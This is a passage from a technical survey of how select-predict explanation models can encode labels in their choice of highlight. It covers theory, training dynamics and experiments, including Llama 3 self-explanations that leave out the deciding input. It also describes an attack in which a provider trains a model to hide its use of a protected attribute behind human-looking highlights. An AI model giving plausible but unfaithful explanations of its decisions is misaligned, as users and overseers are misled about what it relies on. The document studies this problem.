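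Prediction-based encoding is the closest match for a dominant selector whose highlights look sensible, and the Iran/Hawaii selector is a clear case. Marginal encoding has no counterpart in Jacovi and Goldberg's account. In the three-bit example, the selector needs only c, which isn't enough to work out the label, so the selector can't have made the decision. It has determined which evidence counts, and the highlight doesn't show that step.

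The definition can also miss a dominant selector. Suppose "disappointed" occurs in every review that names Iran and in no others, and "interesting" does the same for Hawaii. The selector still chooses between the words based on the country, but the presence of either word now determines whether it is selected, so ENCODE-METER is zero. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in one of these reviews could still change the prediction. The definition considers only inputs that occur in the data, while an account of what the model relies on must also cover altered inputs, so a score of zero does not prove faithfulness.

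In another respect the definition is very strict. Suppose each review has two sentences, and each sentence is equally likely to be a complaint or a neutral remark. Reviews with no complaints are never negative, those with one are negative half the time, and those with two always are. A selector highlights every complaint, much like the "unbiased evidence collector" that Zheng and colleagues recommend. If it highlights only the first sentence, that complaint by itself implies a 75% chance of a negative label. But the second sentence must be neutral because it isn't highlighted, which lowers the chance to 50%.

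This selector encodes, and its ENCODE-METER value over all its highlights is about 0.23 bits. That is more than the 0.15 bits of the selector that conceals c, though few people would call this one more deceptive. Users who know that it highlights every complaint can draw the right conclusion from what it leaves out. ENCODE-METER measures how much the choice of highlight reveals, but whether users are misled depends on how well they understand the selector's rule.

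### Explaining the data or explaining the model

All these calculations need a joint distribution of inputs and labels, and Puli and colleagues point out that researchers often fail to distinguish between two options. Y is the true label under the population distribution when the goal is to explain the data, and the model's own output on the same inputs when the goal is to explain a model. Jethani and colleagues also allow for both. Hsia and colleagues observe that EVAL-X, the test proposed by Jethani and colleagues, does more to justify the label than to explain the model, since it uses a separately trained evaluator instead of the original predictor.

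The value of ENCODE-METER depends on whether it is computed for the true ratings or for the model's own output. In the film example, it is 0.53 bits for the true ratings but 1 bit for the model's output, because the selector's choice completely determines that output.

The two calculations can give opposite results. Suppose the developer now uses this model on new reviews in which the country is unrelated to the rating, so half of the Iran reviews are negative and so are half of the Hawaii reviews. The selector's choice reveals nothing about the true ratings, so the selector no longer encodes with respect to the data, but its choice still determines every output of the model. A user who wants to know why the model called a review negative needs the second calculation, because a low score on the first would falsely reassure them.

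### Selectors that see the label, and explanations in words

The definition assumes that the selector receives only the input. Some methods for explaining a trained model also receive the correct label and search for features that support it. Such a method can give low scores to features that count against the label, so the remaining features may predict it better than the full input does. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. The discharge note says that the patient "denies chest pain", and if the method drops the word "denies", the chance appears to be 80%.

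They prove that when a selector sees only the input, its highlights can't predict the label better on average than the full input does. The film selector stays within this limit because its highlights predict the rating only as well as the country does. For individual inputs, though, a selector that works from the predicted label can make that label look more probable than it is. Puli and colleagues regard leakage as similar to encoding but leave the extension of their definition to future work.

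They also leave out free-text explanations. Their example is a question about who won the ski halfpipe at the X Games three years after her debut in 2021. A highlight could consist of "3 years after her debut in 2021" and "ski halfpipe", which hardly shows how a model arrived at "Eileen Gu". In free text, one could explain that three years after 2021 is 2024 and that Gu won that year. But such an explanation has no mask v and no fixed places in the input, so xᵥ and Eᵥ have no direct equivalents.

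Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, generalise sufficiency from highlights to written explanations. Testing whether a highlight is sufficient means comparing the input with others that have the same selected features. For a written explanation, they compare inputs that could have the same explanation. They have the language model write such inputs, run it on them, and check whether its outputs match the original one. The explanations they tested were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did only slightly better, if at all.

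Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, unless an explanation determines the model's output, it can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. Encoding also depends on the distribution. If every review named Iran, the film selector would always highlight "disappointed", Eᵥ would be constant, and ENCODE-METER would fall from 0.53 bits to zero without any change to the selector.

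## Why does training allow it?

A select-predict model's training loss has no term that penalises encoding. The loss is low when the highlight is short and unbroken and the predictor gets the label right from it, whether or not the selected words are evidence for that label.

In the review "The soup was cold and bland", the highlight "cold and bland" has a penalty of 4 when both weights are 1. The first or last word alone has a penalty of 2. If an accurate selector uses the first-word/last-word code, the predictor makes no mistakes, and the penalty is half that of the meaningful phrase. The fragmentation term favours this code over codes that highlight a single word in the middle of the text, because a middle word needs two switches and has a penalty of 3.

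Replacing the length penalty with a target share of text to highlight doesn't stop the selector from encoding the class in its choice of highlight. If the target is 20% of the text, the selector can highlight the first fifth for one class and the last fifth for the other.

### One selected feature is enough

Jethani and colleagues prove a general version of this point in their Lemma 1. They consider models that maximise the predictor's average log-probability for the correct label, minus a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than input features, the best possible model selects at most one feature from each input.

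The proof gives each of the K classes its own one-feature mask, which is possible because there are D features and K ≤ D. The selector reads the whole input, so if it is flexible enough, it can work out the class and output the matching mask. The predictor then looks up the class that the mask stands for and is always right.

The remaining case is a model that selects two or more features for some inputs. We can keep its empty highlights and replace each of the others with the single feature assigned to the correct class. The predictor is then right whenever it receives a feature. The prediction loss does not rise and the penalty falls, so the original model was not optimal.

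The condition K ≤ D is easy to meet. For example, a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 features, and there are only ten classes. But the lemma also requires that the predictor can recognise blanks. If zeros mark the blanks, the predictor cannot tell whether a pixel whose value is already zero was selected.

The proof holds no matter which feature stands for which class. In a six-word review with two labels, there are 6 × 5 = 30 ways to assign each label its own position, and a penalty on length alone is the same for all of them.

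The code that highlights the fewest words on average also uses the empty mask. If 60% of reviews are positive, the selector can highlight nothing in those and one word in the rest, for an average of 0.4 words per review. This is the default-class Trojan, and here it follows directly from the objective, unless λ is so large that the model does better by giving up accuracy.

When the input doesn't fully determine the label, the selector has to convey a probability instead of a class. Jethani and colleagues show that it can do this with a code that gives each probability its own mask, and that it needs to select only enough features to make that many masks. A text of 100 words has 5,051 masks that select at most two words, which is enough to convey the chance of a positive label in steps of about 0.02 percentage points. This result is weaker than Lemma 1 because it proves that such a code exists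 but not that it is the best solution.

### Why control-flow inputs drop out

Lemma 2 concerns control-flow features, such as troponin in the chest-pain example. Jethani and colleagues assume that the label follows a decision tree. The control-flow features decide which branch applies, and each branch ends in a rule that uses a different set of features.

In the paper's illustration, an input has eleven features. The label depends on features 1 to 8 if the eleventh is zero or more, and on features 4 to 10 otherwise. The proof compares two selectors. One shows every feature that affected the label, including the eleventh, so it shows nine features in the first case and eight in the second. The other leaves out the eleventh and shows eight or seven.

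The second selector loses no accuracy because its choice of features indicates which rule applies. A predictor that receives features 1 to 8, for example, can use the first rule. Both models predict as well as the data allow, but the second leaves the eleventh feature out of every highlight, even though that feature affects every label. Its highlights are therefore one feature shorter, so any penalty on length favours it.

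In the three-bit example, showing c along with the relevant bit allows the same accuracy as hiding c. But at λ per bit shown, the penalty is 2λ instead of λ, so the selector that hides c, and therefore encodes, scores better on the objective.

The assumption that each branch uses different features is essential. Suppose the label copies a when c = 1 and reverses it when c = 0. Both rules use only a, so the predictor could not determine which rule to apply from seeing a alone.

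The proof also compares only two selectors. In the original three-bit example, a selector that simply encodes the more probable label does better than both. It shows nothing when that label is 0 and any single bit when that label is 1. Accuracy stays at 90%, and the average highlight is half a bit long. An objective that favours dropping the control-flow input may therefore favour dropping the evidence as well.

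L2X has a fixed limit of k features, which changes what training rewards. With a limit of two bits, L2X could show c without penalty. Jethani and colleagues conclude that L2X's training favors omitting control-flow features only when k is set to the smallest number that still allows the best predictions.

### Labels hidden in nodes that every graph contains

Azzolin and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for graph networks, working from the training losses of particular published models. They define an *anchor set* as a set of nodes, one for each class, that appear in every graph. Because every graph contains these nodes, their presence carries no information about the label.

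Their example is a set of graphs with red and blue nodes connected at random. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. Each graph also contains one green node and one violet node, connected to nothing. The selector counts the red and blue nodes, then highlights the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The predictor outputs "positive" for violet and "negative" for green. The predictor is always right, though no highlight contains a red or blue node.

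The theorem covers five architectures (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN). For each, some model of this kind reaches the lowest possible true risk, which is the training loss averaged over the whole data distribution.

SMGNN's training loss penalizes larger highlights, which can favor an uninformative one. It adds λ₁/|V| to the prediction loss for each selected node, where |V| is the number of nodes in the graph, and includes a term that is lowest when every score is 0 or 1. In a graph with seven blue nodes, five red, one green and one violet, highlighting the violet node adds λ₁/14. Highlighting all seven blue nodes would prove that blue is in the majority, whatever the rest of the graph contained, but it adds λ₁/2.

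A single blue node would also incur a penalty of λ₁/14, so selecting an irrelevant node instead does not give a lower loss. The loss is also the same whether a blue node or a violet one marks a positive graph, and it does not change if green and violet are swapped. Azzolin and colleagues point out that two optimal models could therefore give the same explanation for opposite labels.

The theorem rests on three assumptions besides the anchor set:

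- The graph fully determines its label, so the prediction loss can fall to zero.
- Selection is hard, meaning that each node receives either the top score of 1 or a fixed low score. The low score is 0 in some of the architectures and a preset baseline in others.
- The highlight contains at least one node. Without this condition, an empty highlight would be cheaper still.

Azzolin and colleagues extend the result so that it no longer requires the same nodes to appear in every graph. The extension allows larger subgraphs that occur only in some graphs, provided that the selector can divide them into separate groups for the classes and always find one from the right group. For all five architectures, the training loss is then no higher than with the true explanation, as long as the uninformative subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation. The proof uses the size of the true explanation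 but not its content.

The loss in CAL also depends on the complement, the unselected part of the graph. A second classifier receives the complement and is trained to give every class the same probability. This doesn't ensure that the complement holds no information about the label, because the second classifier can meet the requirement by ignoring its input. All the red and blue nodes can therefore stay in the complement while this term of the loss remains at its minimum.

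Both results describe possible solutions but don't establish which one training will reach. The anchor-set theorem shows that green-and-violet models are among the best, alongside others that may be more informative. Lemma 1 goes further by excluding long highlights from the optimum, but a trained network may not reach the optimum. Azzolin and colleagues stress that their theorem proves only that such models exist. They note that the randomness of training can instead lead a model to sensible highlights, as it did in some of their experiments, but that practitioners can't control which outcome occurs.

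### How the two components lock together

The solution training reaches depends on how the selector and predictor respond to each other. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes how they can get stuck, which it calls *interlocking*. The predictor learns only from what the selector shows it, so it becomes good at using those parts of the text and remains poor at using the rest. If the selector then shows it other parts, the loss increases.

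It illustrates the problem with a text of two sentences, of which the first is more informative. The losses in its example, which both components share, are:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector shows sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best cell has a loss of 1. But suppose that, after an unlucky start, the selector shows sentence 2 and the predictor has adapted to it, giving a loss of 2. The loss rises to 10 if only the selector switches, and to 20 if only the predictor does. Neither can lower the loss alone, so this cell is a Nash equilibrium.

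Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. Let p be the probability that the selector shows sentence 1. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in p. With only the two predictors in the table, the lines are 2 + 8p for the one fitted to sentence 2 and 20 − 19p for the one fitted to sentence 1. A predictor that adapts fully to the selector always achieves the lower of the two losses. This loss starts at 2 when p = 0, rises to about 7.3 when p = 2/3, and then falls to 1 at p = 1. Small steps away from p = 0 therefore increase the loss, and training reverses them.

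The paper proves that the loss has this general shape for any number of predictors. Once the predictor has adapted, the loss is concave in the selector's policy, because it is the lowest of a family of straight lines. Mixing two policies therefore never gives a lower loss than the weighted average of their separate losses. Intuitively, one predictor that handles several kinds of highlight does no better than several predictors that each specialise in one. Concavity means that any policy that always makes the same choice for a given text can become a trap, but it doesn't guarantee one, since a straight line sloping down to the best solution is also concave.

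*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* reports an experiment that induced the problem with beer reviews. The predictor first trained on only the opening sentence of each review, and then both components trained together to predict the palate rating. Opening sentences usually describe appearance, and annotators had marked text about palate there in only 0.2% of the test reviews. With ten rounds of initial training, the standard model highlighted the first sentence in 63.9% of test reviews. With twenty rounds, it did so in all of them, but its accuracy was still 75.6%, compared with 83.8% under normal training. Accuracy alone would therefore hardly have revealed how poor the highlights were.

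Concavity may not fully explain that last result. The researchers also used a soft-attention objective to guide the selector, which in theory avoids this problem, but the model still highlighted the first sentence in 97.3% of reviews. They suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small for it to recover.

Interlocking also differs from encoding. A selector that highlights the first sentence of every review conveys nothing by its choice, and the predictor does rely on that sentence. Azzolin and colleagues draw a related distinction between interlocking, which traps a model in a worse solution than it could have reached, and an uninformative code, which can be optimal.

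In the two-sentence example, "always show sentence 1" is the best policy only among selectors that ignore what they read. A selector that classifies the text first can show sentence 1 for negative texts and sentence 2 for positive ones, so that the choice of sentence tells the predictor the label. If the text determines the label, the loss is then zero, lower than that of always showing the better sentence. Fixing the training dynamics so that the model escapes the trap could therefore lead it to this code instead of to good evidence.

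### Correlations that the selection creates

The same tendency of the predictor to adapt can turn a small chance imbalance in what the selector highlights into a code. The predictor learns from the imbalance, and training then rewards the selector for increasing it. Liu and colleagues argue that this can happen even in clean data, where the highlighted words have no relationship with the label.

In an invented example, half of 1,000 reviews are positive, every review contains a full stop and a comma, and the selector highlights one of the two. At first, it highlights the full stop slightly more often in positive reviews than in negative ones. Each row of the table gives the loss for a positive review once the predictor has adapted to the selector's current choices.

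| Positive reviews with the full stop highlighted | Negative reviews with the full stop highlighted | Chance of "positive" given a full stop | Loss if a positive review shows the full stop | Loss if it shows the comma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 of 500 | 240 of 500 | 52% | 0.94 bits | 1.06 bits |
| 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 60% | 0.74 bits | 1.32 bits |
| 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits |

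In the first row, the full stop is only slightly better than the comma for a positive review, and the comma is slightly better for a negative one. This small difference is enough for training to move a selector that can tell the reviews apart towards the second row, where the difference is larger, and then towards the third. Each step reduces the loss. If the initial difference had been reversed, the full stop would have come to indicate a negative review.

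Liu and colleagues use a causal graph to explain how the correlation arises. Each update to the selector depends on both the pattern it highlighted and the correct label. The updated selector is therefore a common effect of the two, and conditioning on it can make them dependent, just as two independent coin flips become dependent once we know they match.

Meaningful words have an early advantage in training, because a word like "bland" is informative before the selector and predictor have coordinated. That may be one reason why training often produces sensible highlights. This advantage gives less protection when the evidence is spread over many words and the length limit allows only a few.

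To show how readily the predictor adapts, Liu and colleagues removed accuracy from the selector's objective. The selector learned only to keep about 10% of each beer review, regardless of the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to that of a predictor trained on the full texts. Given the same fragments, the full-text predictor was right only about 58% of the time. The researchers conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to rely on trivial patterns.

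The experiment supports only part of the argument. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorised the training fragments. The 58% figure may also understate the fragments' content, since the full-text predictor was never trained on fragments. The experiment shows that a predictor will fit whatever it receives, but it can't show a selector strengthening a correlation, because this selector was not rewarded for doing so.

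### The pull of human highlights

Some developers add a term that penalises the selector when its highlights differ from those people have marked. Highlighting a full stop is then heavily penalised, so the term should discourage the cruder Trojans. But it also rewards the selector for highlighting words people would mark, even when it relies on others. In Jacovi and Goldberg's film example, the selector relies on "Iran" and highlights "disappointed".

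In the example of the 1,000 invented film reviews, suppose annotators mark "disappointed" in negative reviews and "interesting" in positive ones, and never mark the country. A selector that highlights the country allows 90% accuracy but never matches the annotators. One that always highlights "disappointed" allows 50% accuracy and matches them half the time. The dominant selector reads the country and then highlights the word that fits the more likely label, which allows 90% accuracy and matches the annotators 90% of the time. It therefore scores highest on the combined objective.

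The incentive exists whether or not the country is a controversial clue. If annotators mark the phrases that support the correct label, a selector has to infer the label before it can imitate them. A selector that receives a predicted label does not need to infer one.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility is best seen as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. People explain themselves sometimes to teach and sometimes to persuade. A model's user wants to understand its decision and gains nothing from being persuaded that the decision is right, least of all when it is wrong. Training a model to give plausible explanations serves a goal that its user does not share, which Jacovi and Goldberg regard as an ethical problem.

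Azzolin and colleagues tested a version of the film example on images of handwritten digits converted to graphs. They coloured two corner patches of each image according to the digit it showed, then trained two models to classify the images while highlighting only the digit and its immediate surroundings, as a person would. Accuracy and agreement with the desired highlights both exceeded 99%. But when they gave the corners the colours of a different digit, accuracy fell to 0.1% in one model and 3.4% in the other, below the 10% expected from guessing. Blacking out the digit instead reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, so the models needed both the digit and the colours, although their highlights showed only the digit.

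The researchers designed this as an attack in which a provider hides a model's use of a protected attribute. The training objective combined a prediction loss with a term for matching chosen highlights. A developer who wanted the model to reason as people do could use the same objective.

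## Has it been found in trained models?

Researchers have found select-predict models that learned, through ordinary training, to convey the answer by their choice of highlight. In the clearest case, Jethani and colleagues (2021) trained L2X on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and let it select one of the 784 pixels in each image. It classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary network that received every pixel.

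To measure how much the selected pixel values reveal on their own, the researchers trained a separate evaluator on random subsets of pixels, so that it could not learn L2X's selection patterns. Given the single pixel L2X highlighted in each image, the evaluator was right 11.4% of the time, about what it would score by always answering with the most common digit. That figure may be slightly too low, because the evaluator was trained on images with about half of their pixels visible but tested on images with only one. But no classifier could get close to L2X's 96% accuracy from the brightness of one pixel, so most of that accuracy must have come from which pixel L2X chose.

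Jethani and colleagues chose a limit of one pixel by testing limits from 1 to 200 pixels and keeping the smallest that stayed within 5% of the full network's accuracy. A developer who wanted short explanations might do the same, but this rule favours encoding because a code needs fewer pixels than real evidence does.

They repeated the comparison with INVASE and with BASE-X, a jointly trained baseline they built. They also used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart.

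| Method | Digits: model's accuracy | Digits: accuracy from selected values alone | X-rays: model's accuracy | X-rays: accuracy from selected values alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | at least 73.0% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |

On the X-rays, the evaluator did little better than guessing, and with only 300 test images, even 54% accuracy could be due to chance. Two radiologists ranked the highlights of four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57. REAL-X, which doesn't train its predictor on the selector's choices, came first. On the digits, the evaluator reached 86.7% accuracy from REAL-X's highlights, so it could recognise a digit when the highlights contained enough of it.

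The INVASE result is harder to interpret. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. A selector that never varies its choice cannot encode the digit, so either the small variations carried a lot of information or the evaluator underestimated how much those pixels reveal. BASE-X looks more like a case of real encoding, because it marked the digits 1 and 7 by selecting a few pixels or none, treating them much like a default class.

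The same researchers also tested whether training drops control-flow inputs, as their Lemma 2 predicts. They used three simulated datasets with eleven features, in which the eleventh determines which rule produces the label. INVASE selected that feature for 38% to 47% of inputs, BASE-X for 25% to 35%, and L2X for 24%, 31% and 62%. Training moved these models towards leaving the feature out, but none of them dropped it completely. The researchers attribute INVASE's selection of the feature to incomplete optimisation, and L2X's to a limit loose enough to include it without penalty.

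### Beer reviews

The early evidence for text comes from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which reported colour words as a possible code. The model used Lei and colleagues' design and received only the sentences about a beer's appearance. It incurred a penalty if it selected more than three fragments or more than 20% of the words. One favourable review praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", but the model highlighted "dark-brown/black color".

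The model classified 76.4% of the development reviews correctly, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that received all the words. The paper takes the gap as a sign of a code that worked on the training reviews but failed to generalise. But a selector that picked weak evidence would also leave a gap. The researchers also had not balanced the two classes, so the model may have classified some reviews correctly by favouring the more common label.

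The same paper has stronger evidence from its "introspective" selector, which receives a classifier's prediction along with the text. On a balanced version of the appearance task, the researchers limited highlights to about eight words, then trained another classifier on the words each selector had left out.

| Selector | Accuracy from the highlight | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
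| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Standard | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Introspective | 87.0% | 85.8% |

A classifier with the full text reached 87.1%, so the introspective highlights appeared to contain everything needed for the prediction. Yet removing them reduced accuracy less than removing random words did. Repetition within the reviews can't easily explain this, because it would reduce the effect of removing random words just as much. Another possibility is that the selector encoded the label in the pattern of blanks and the second classifier used that code, since the pattern is also visible in the remaining words.

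The introspective selector did somewhat better on a task with 19 classes, where the model had to name the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence. Accuracy was 56.6% after removing its highlights, 64.9% after removing random words, and 36.8% after removing the standard model's highlights. The introspective selector's highlights therefore contained some of the evidence, but much less than the standard model's.

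On full beer reviews, where the model also had to find the passage about appearance, the introspective model was more accurate than the standard model but selected worse highlights. With 10% of the words selected, it was right 87.1% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the standard model. But only 68.4% of the words it selected fell within the passages that annotators had marked, compared with 86.1% for the standard model. A developer who compared the two models on accuracy alone would have chosen the one with the worse explanations.

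### Traces in masks and punctuation

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for Trojans in models that other researchers had proposed. They discarded the text and trained a recurrent network to predict each model's decision from the mask alone. The table shows the network's accuracy on six datasets of reviews, news, medical findings and newsgroup posts. Gaps mark cases where training did not converge.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues' model | Bastings and colleagues' model | FRESH |
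|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| AG News | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| IMDB | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3% | 33.5% | – | 38.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5.0% | – | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| Elec | 50.0% | 60.8% | – | 58.4% |

In nearly every case the mask revealed something about the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg say this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the mask in this way, only that nothing guarantees it doesn't. A mask can also be informative when the selector isn't using it as a code for the label. If unhappy customers tend to save their complaints for the end of a review, a selector that highlights complaints will select later words in negative reviews, and the mask will predict the label.

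FRESH gives a rough idea of how far masks might beat chance without a learned code, because its selector gets no reward for helping the predictor. Its masks still beat chance on all six datasets. On IMDB the margin was 4 points, compared with 19 for Lei and colleagues' model, so joint training could have produced a code there. On Elec the margins were closer, at 8 points for FRESH and 11 for Lei and colleagues' model, and on Evidence Inference FRESH's masks revealed more. The mask test alone is therefore weak evidence that joint training taught these models to encode.

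A second test tried to predict the model's decision from ten counts taken from the highlighted text, including the numbers of commas, full stops, dashes, brackets, capital letters and selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg compared the results with predictions from the same counts in the full text, a better baseline than chance because some kinds of article contain more punctuation than others. On AG News, predictions from the full-text counts matched the decision 41.4% of the time. Predictions from the highlight counts matched it 46.8% of the time for Lei and colleagues' model, 47.7% for Bastings and colleagues' model and 43.3% for FRESH. Across all datasets, using the highlights instead of the full text raised accuracy by between 0.8 and 6.6 percentage points.

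These tests look for Trojans and would miss a dominant selector that highlights sensible words. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated that failure with invented examples but did not measure it.

### Starting the selector with a code

If small accidental patterns can grow into codes, a selector that already has part of a code should be especially likely to keep it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *FR*, using beer reviews rated for palate. They first trained the selector alone to include the first word of reviews in one class and omit it in the other. They stopped once the selector followed this rule in more than a set share of reviews, then added an untrained predictor and trained the two together in the usual way.

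They scored the highlights by F1, which combines the share of highlighted words that annotators had marked with the share of the annotators' marked words that the model highlighted. The first row of the table gives the results for the same model without the special start.

| How often the selector followed the rule at the start | Final accuracy | Highlight F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special start | 90.0% | 65.5 |
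| 63.1% | 87.2% | 43.9 |
| 66.6% | 83.9% | 42.7 |
| 71.3% | 84.1% | 10.8 |
| 75.5% | 87.6% | 8.8 |

Annotators had marked about 12% of the words, and the last model selected about 15%. Choosing that many words at random would give an F1 of about 13, so the model's highlights matched the annotations less well than random words would. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of the model with an F1 of 43.9, so a developer could not have detected the problem from the accuracy figures.

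The sharp fall between the third and fourth rows suggests a tipping point, beyond which the predictor relies on the code and training no longer removes it. But this is one series of runs on one dataset, and the scores don't show whether the finished models still used the first word or had switched to another signal. A model in which both components share one text encoder kept an F1 between 51.0 and 63.4 under the same treatment, so the special start doesn't always ruin the highlights.

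Poor highlights also appeared when training started normally. Liu and colleagues trained the standard model on hotel reviews rated for cleanliness. When they gave it three network layers instead of one, its accuracy rose from 96.0% to 97.0%, but the F1 of its highlights against the annotators' fell from 31.6 to 9.4. Annotators had marked about 9% of the words and the three-layer model selected about 10%, so an F1 of 9.4 is no better than chance.

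Low overlap doesn't prove that the model encoded the label. Guests who like a hotel tend to praise all of it, so words about breakfast or friendly staff may be real evidence of a high cleanliness rating. In one failure case from the same paper, the shared-encoder model highlighted such words. F1 doesn't measure whether the selected words predict the rating by themselves, which a developer would need to know.

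Individual examples look like stronger evidence. One standard model in the 2022 paper judged a beer's aroma from a single dash. Three years later, Liu and colleagues presented a similar example with a full stop, but two examples can't show how common such highlights are.

In the 2025 paper's more systematic test, Liu and colleagues trained a second selector, the attacker, to find parts of a beer review that would make the predictor give the wrong answer. The attacker succeeded against the standard model in a large majority of cases, which they take as proof that the predictor had learned trivial patterns. This conclusion seems too strong. A reviewer who likes a beer's smell may dislike its taste, so the attacker could have found real criticism in a positive review rather than a meaningless full stop.

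### Graph networks

The broadest recent test comes from Azzolin and colleagues, who trained three kinds of graph network with their usual losses. GSAT and SMGNN fall under their theorem about uninformative optimal solutions. DIR doesn't, because it always keeps a fixed share of the graph. The researchers used four datasets:

- the artificial graphs of red and blue nodes, each with one irrelevant green and one irrelevant violet node
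- handwritten digits converted to graphs
- MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations
- sentences from film reviews, each with an added comma and full stop

Each cell below shows the model's accuracy, then the share of highlights that failed a check. In the check, the researchers kept the highlight, removed other parts of the graph and looked for a change in the prediction. They did not run it on two models that had learned too little.

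| Dataset | GSAT | DIR | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 100.0% / 59.3% | 98.0% / 70.2% | 98.9% / 86.8% |
| Digits | 94.7% / 2.4% | 20.0% / – | 86.8% / 99.5% |
| Molecules | 80.6% / 64.5% | 53.5% / – | 77.9% / 75.2% |
| Film reviews | 84.0% / 0.0% | 82.5% / 49.5% | 83.0% / 4.3% |

On the coloured graphs, DIR and SMGNN highlighted green and violet nodes. This is the strongest result of the set, because a model that is right 98% of the time must have counted the red and blue nodes, and the highlights don't show that it did.

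On the digits, SMGNN highlighted background pixels, while GSAT highlighted the digit itself. On the film reviews, SMGNN's highlights were sound and consisted mostly of emotional words. DIR selected punctuation and words such as "the". GSAT highlighted the whole sentence, which passes the check but explains nothing. On the molecules, both working models selected single atoms that reveal little about the label, instead of the chemical groups that matter.

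The same architecture could therefore give good highlights on one dataset and empty ones on another, and neither the architecture nor the dataset determined which it gave. High accuracy did not indicate good highlights either. SMGNN was 98.9% accurate on the coloured graphs, where its highlights were meaningless, and 83.0% accurate on the film reviews, where they were sensible.

Azzolin and colleagues made the failure easier to find. They tuned the models towards small highlights and cut the share of the graph that DIR keeps from 50% to 1% on the coloured graphs, and from 60% to 10% on the film reviews. Accuracy fell by only about two points in each case. They also added irrelevant nodes to every graph in two of the datasets. Their check can raise false alarms, since a model whose highlights are sound may still perform poorly on a graph with missing parts. Highlighting background pixels on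 the digits is the least artificial of the failures, because any image has a background.

In a separate experiment, the researchers deliberately induced the failure. They chose an irrelevant highlight for each class, such as a comma or a patch of background, and trained the models to output it while still predicting correctly. In eleven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, the models' highlights matched the chosen ones with an F1 of at least 92%. Accuracy mostly stayed within about two points of normal training. On the digits, GSAT's accuracy fell by about one point, but DIR's rose from 41.8% to 94.7% and SMGNN's from 89.9% to 95.3%. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that encoding the label in the highlight can help a model learn. If so, ordinary training could favour such a code even without a penalty on length.

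### Language models that choose their own important words

A language model can answer a question and then list the words that mattered. The list resembles a highlight, but the model isn't a select-predict model, because its answer can depend on words outside the list. The list can still omit an input that determined which words mattered.

Puli and colleagues tested for this in 2024 with Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They generated 10,000 short reviews in which one adjective describes the reviewer's day and another describes the film. Each review ends with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", and the second ending means that the adjective given for the day applies to the film. They prompted Llama 3 to give the sentiment about the film and then explain it in as few words as possible, including all the words it had looked at.

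One review called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow". Llama 3 selected "hollow" when the review ended with "that is it", and "resplendent" when it ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. Its choice therefore depended on the closing sentence, but it did not select that sentence. On more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that applied to the film and left out the sentence that determined which one applied.

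This is marginal encoding, with the closing sentence as the control-flow input. On the 8,136 reviews with the five most common selections, the researchers measured an ENCODE-METER of 0.114 nats (about 0.16 bits), close to the 0.15 bits of the three-bit example, which has the same structure. STRIPE-X, their combined score, also flagged the selections as encoding.

The experiment's reviews came from a template built around a control-flow input, and real reviews seldom end with an instruction to swap two words. The prompt also made conflicting demands, since a model that lists as few words as possible will tend to drop the closing sentence. Joint training of a selector and a predictor can't have caused this result. A simpler explanation is that people, too, tend to name the word that expresses the sentiment and take the instruction for granted.

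Later studies of self-explanation cover newer models but mostly ask for something other than a highlight. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), the closest to the Llama 3 test, trains models to name the word that most influenced their answer, using words picked out by a separate attribution method. The paper acknowledges that no true explanations are available to train on. A single word also couldn't have revealed the problem in Llama 3's selections, because a complete answer needs both the adjective and the closing sentence.

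In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own prediction would change. Performance improved by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This is encouraging evidence of self-knowledge, but a model could change its prediction by replacing "hollow" with "superb" without mentioning the sentence that made "hollow" the relevant word.

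*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question with one or two details changed, first without the explanation and then with it. This test can catch a missing control-flow input, because a predictor that doesn't know a detail mattered will predict wrongly when that detail changes.

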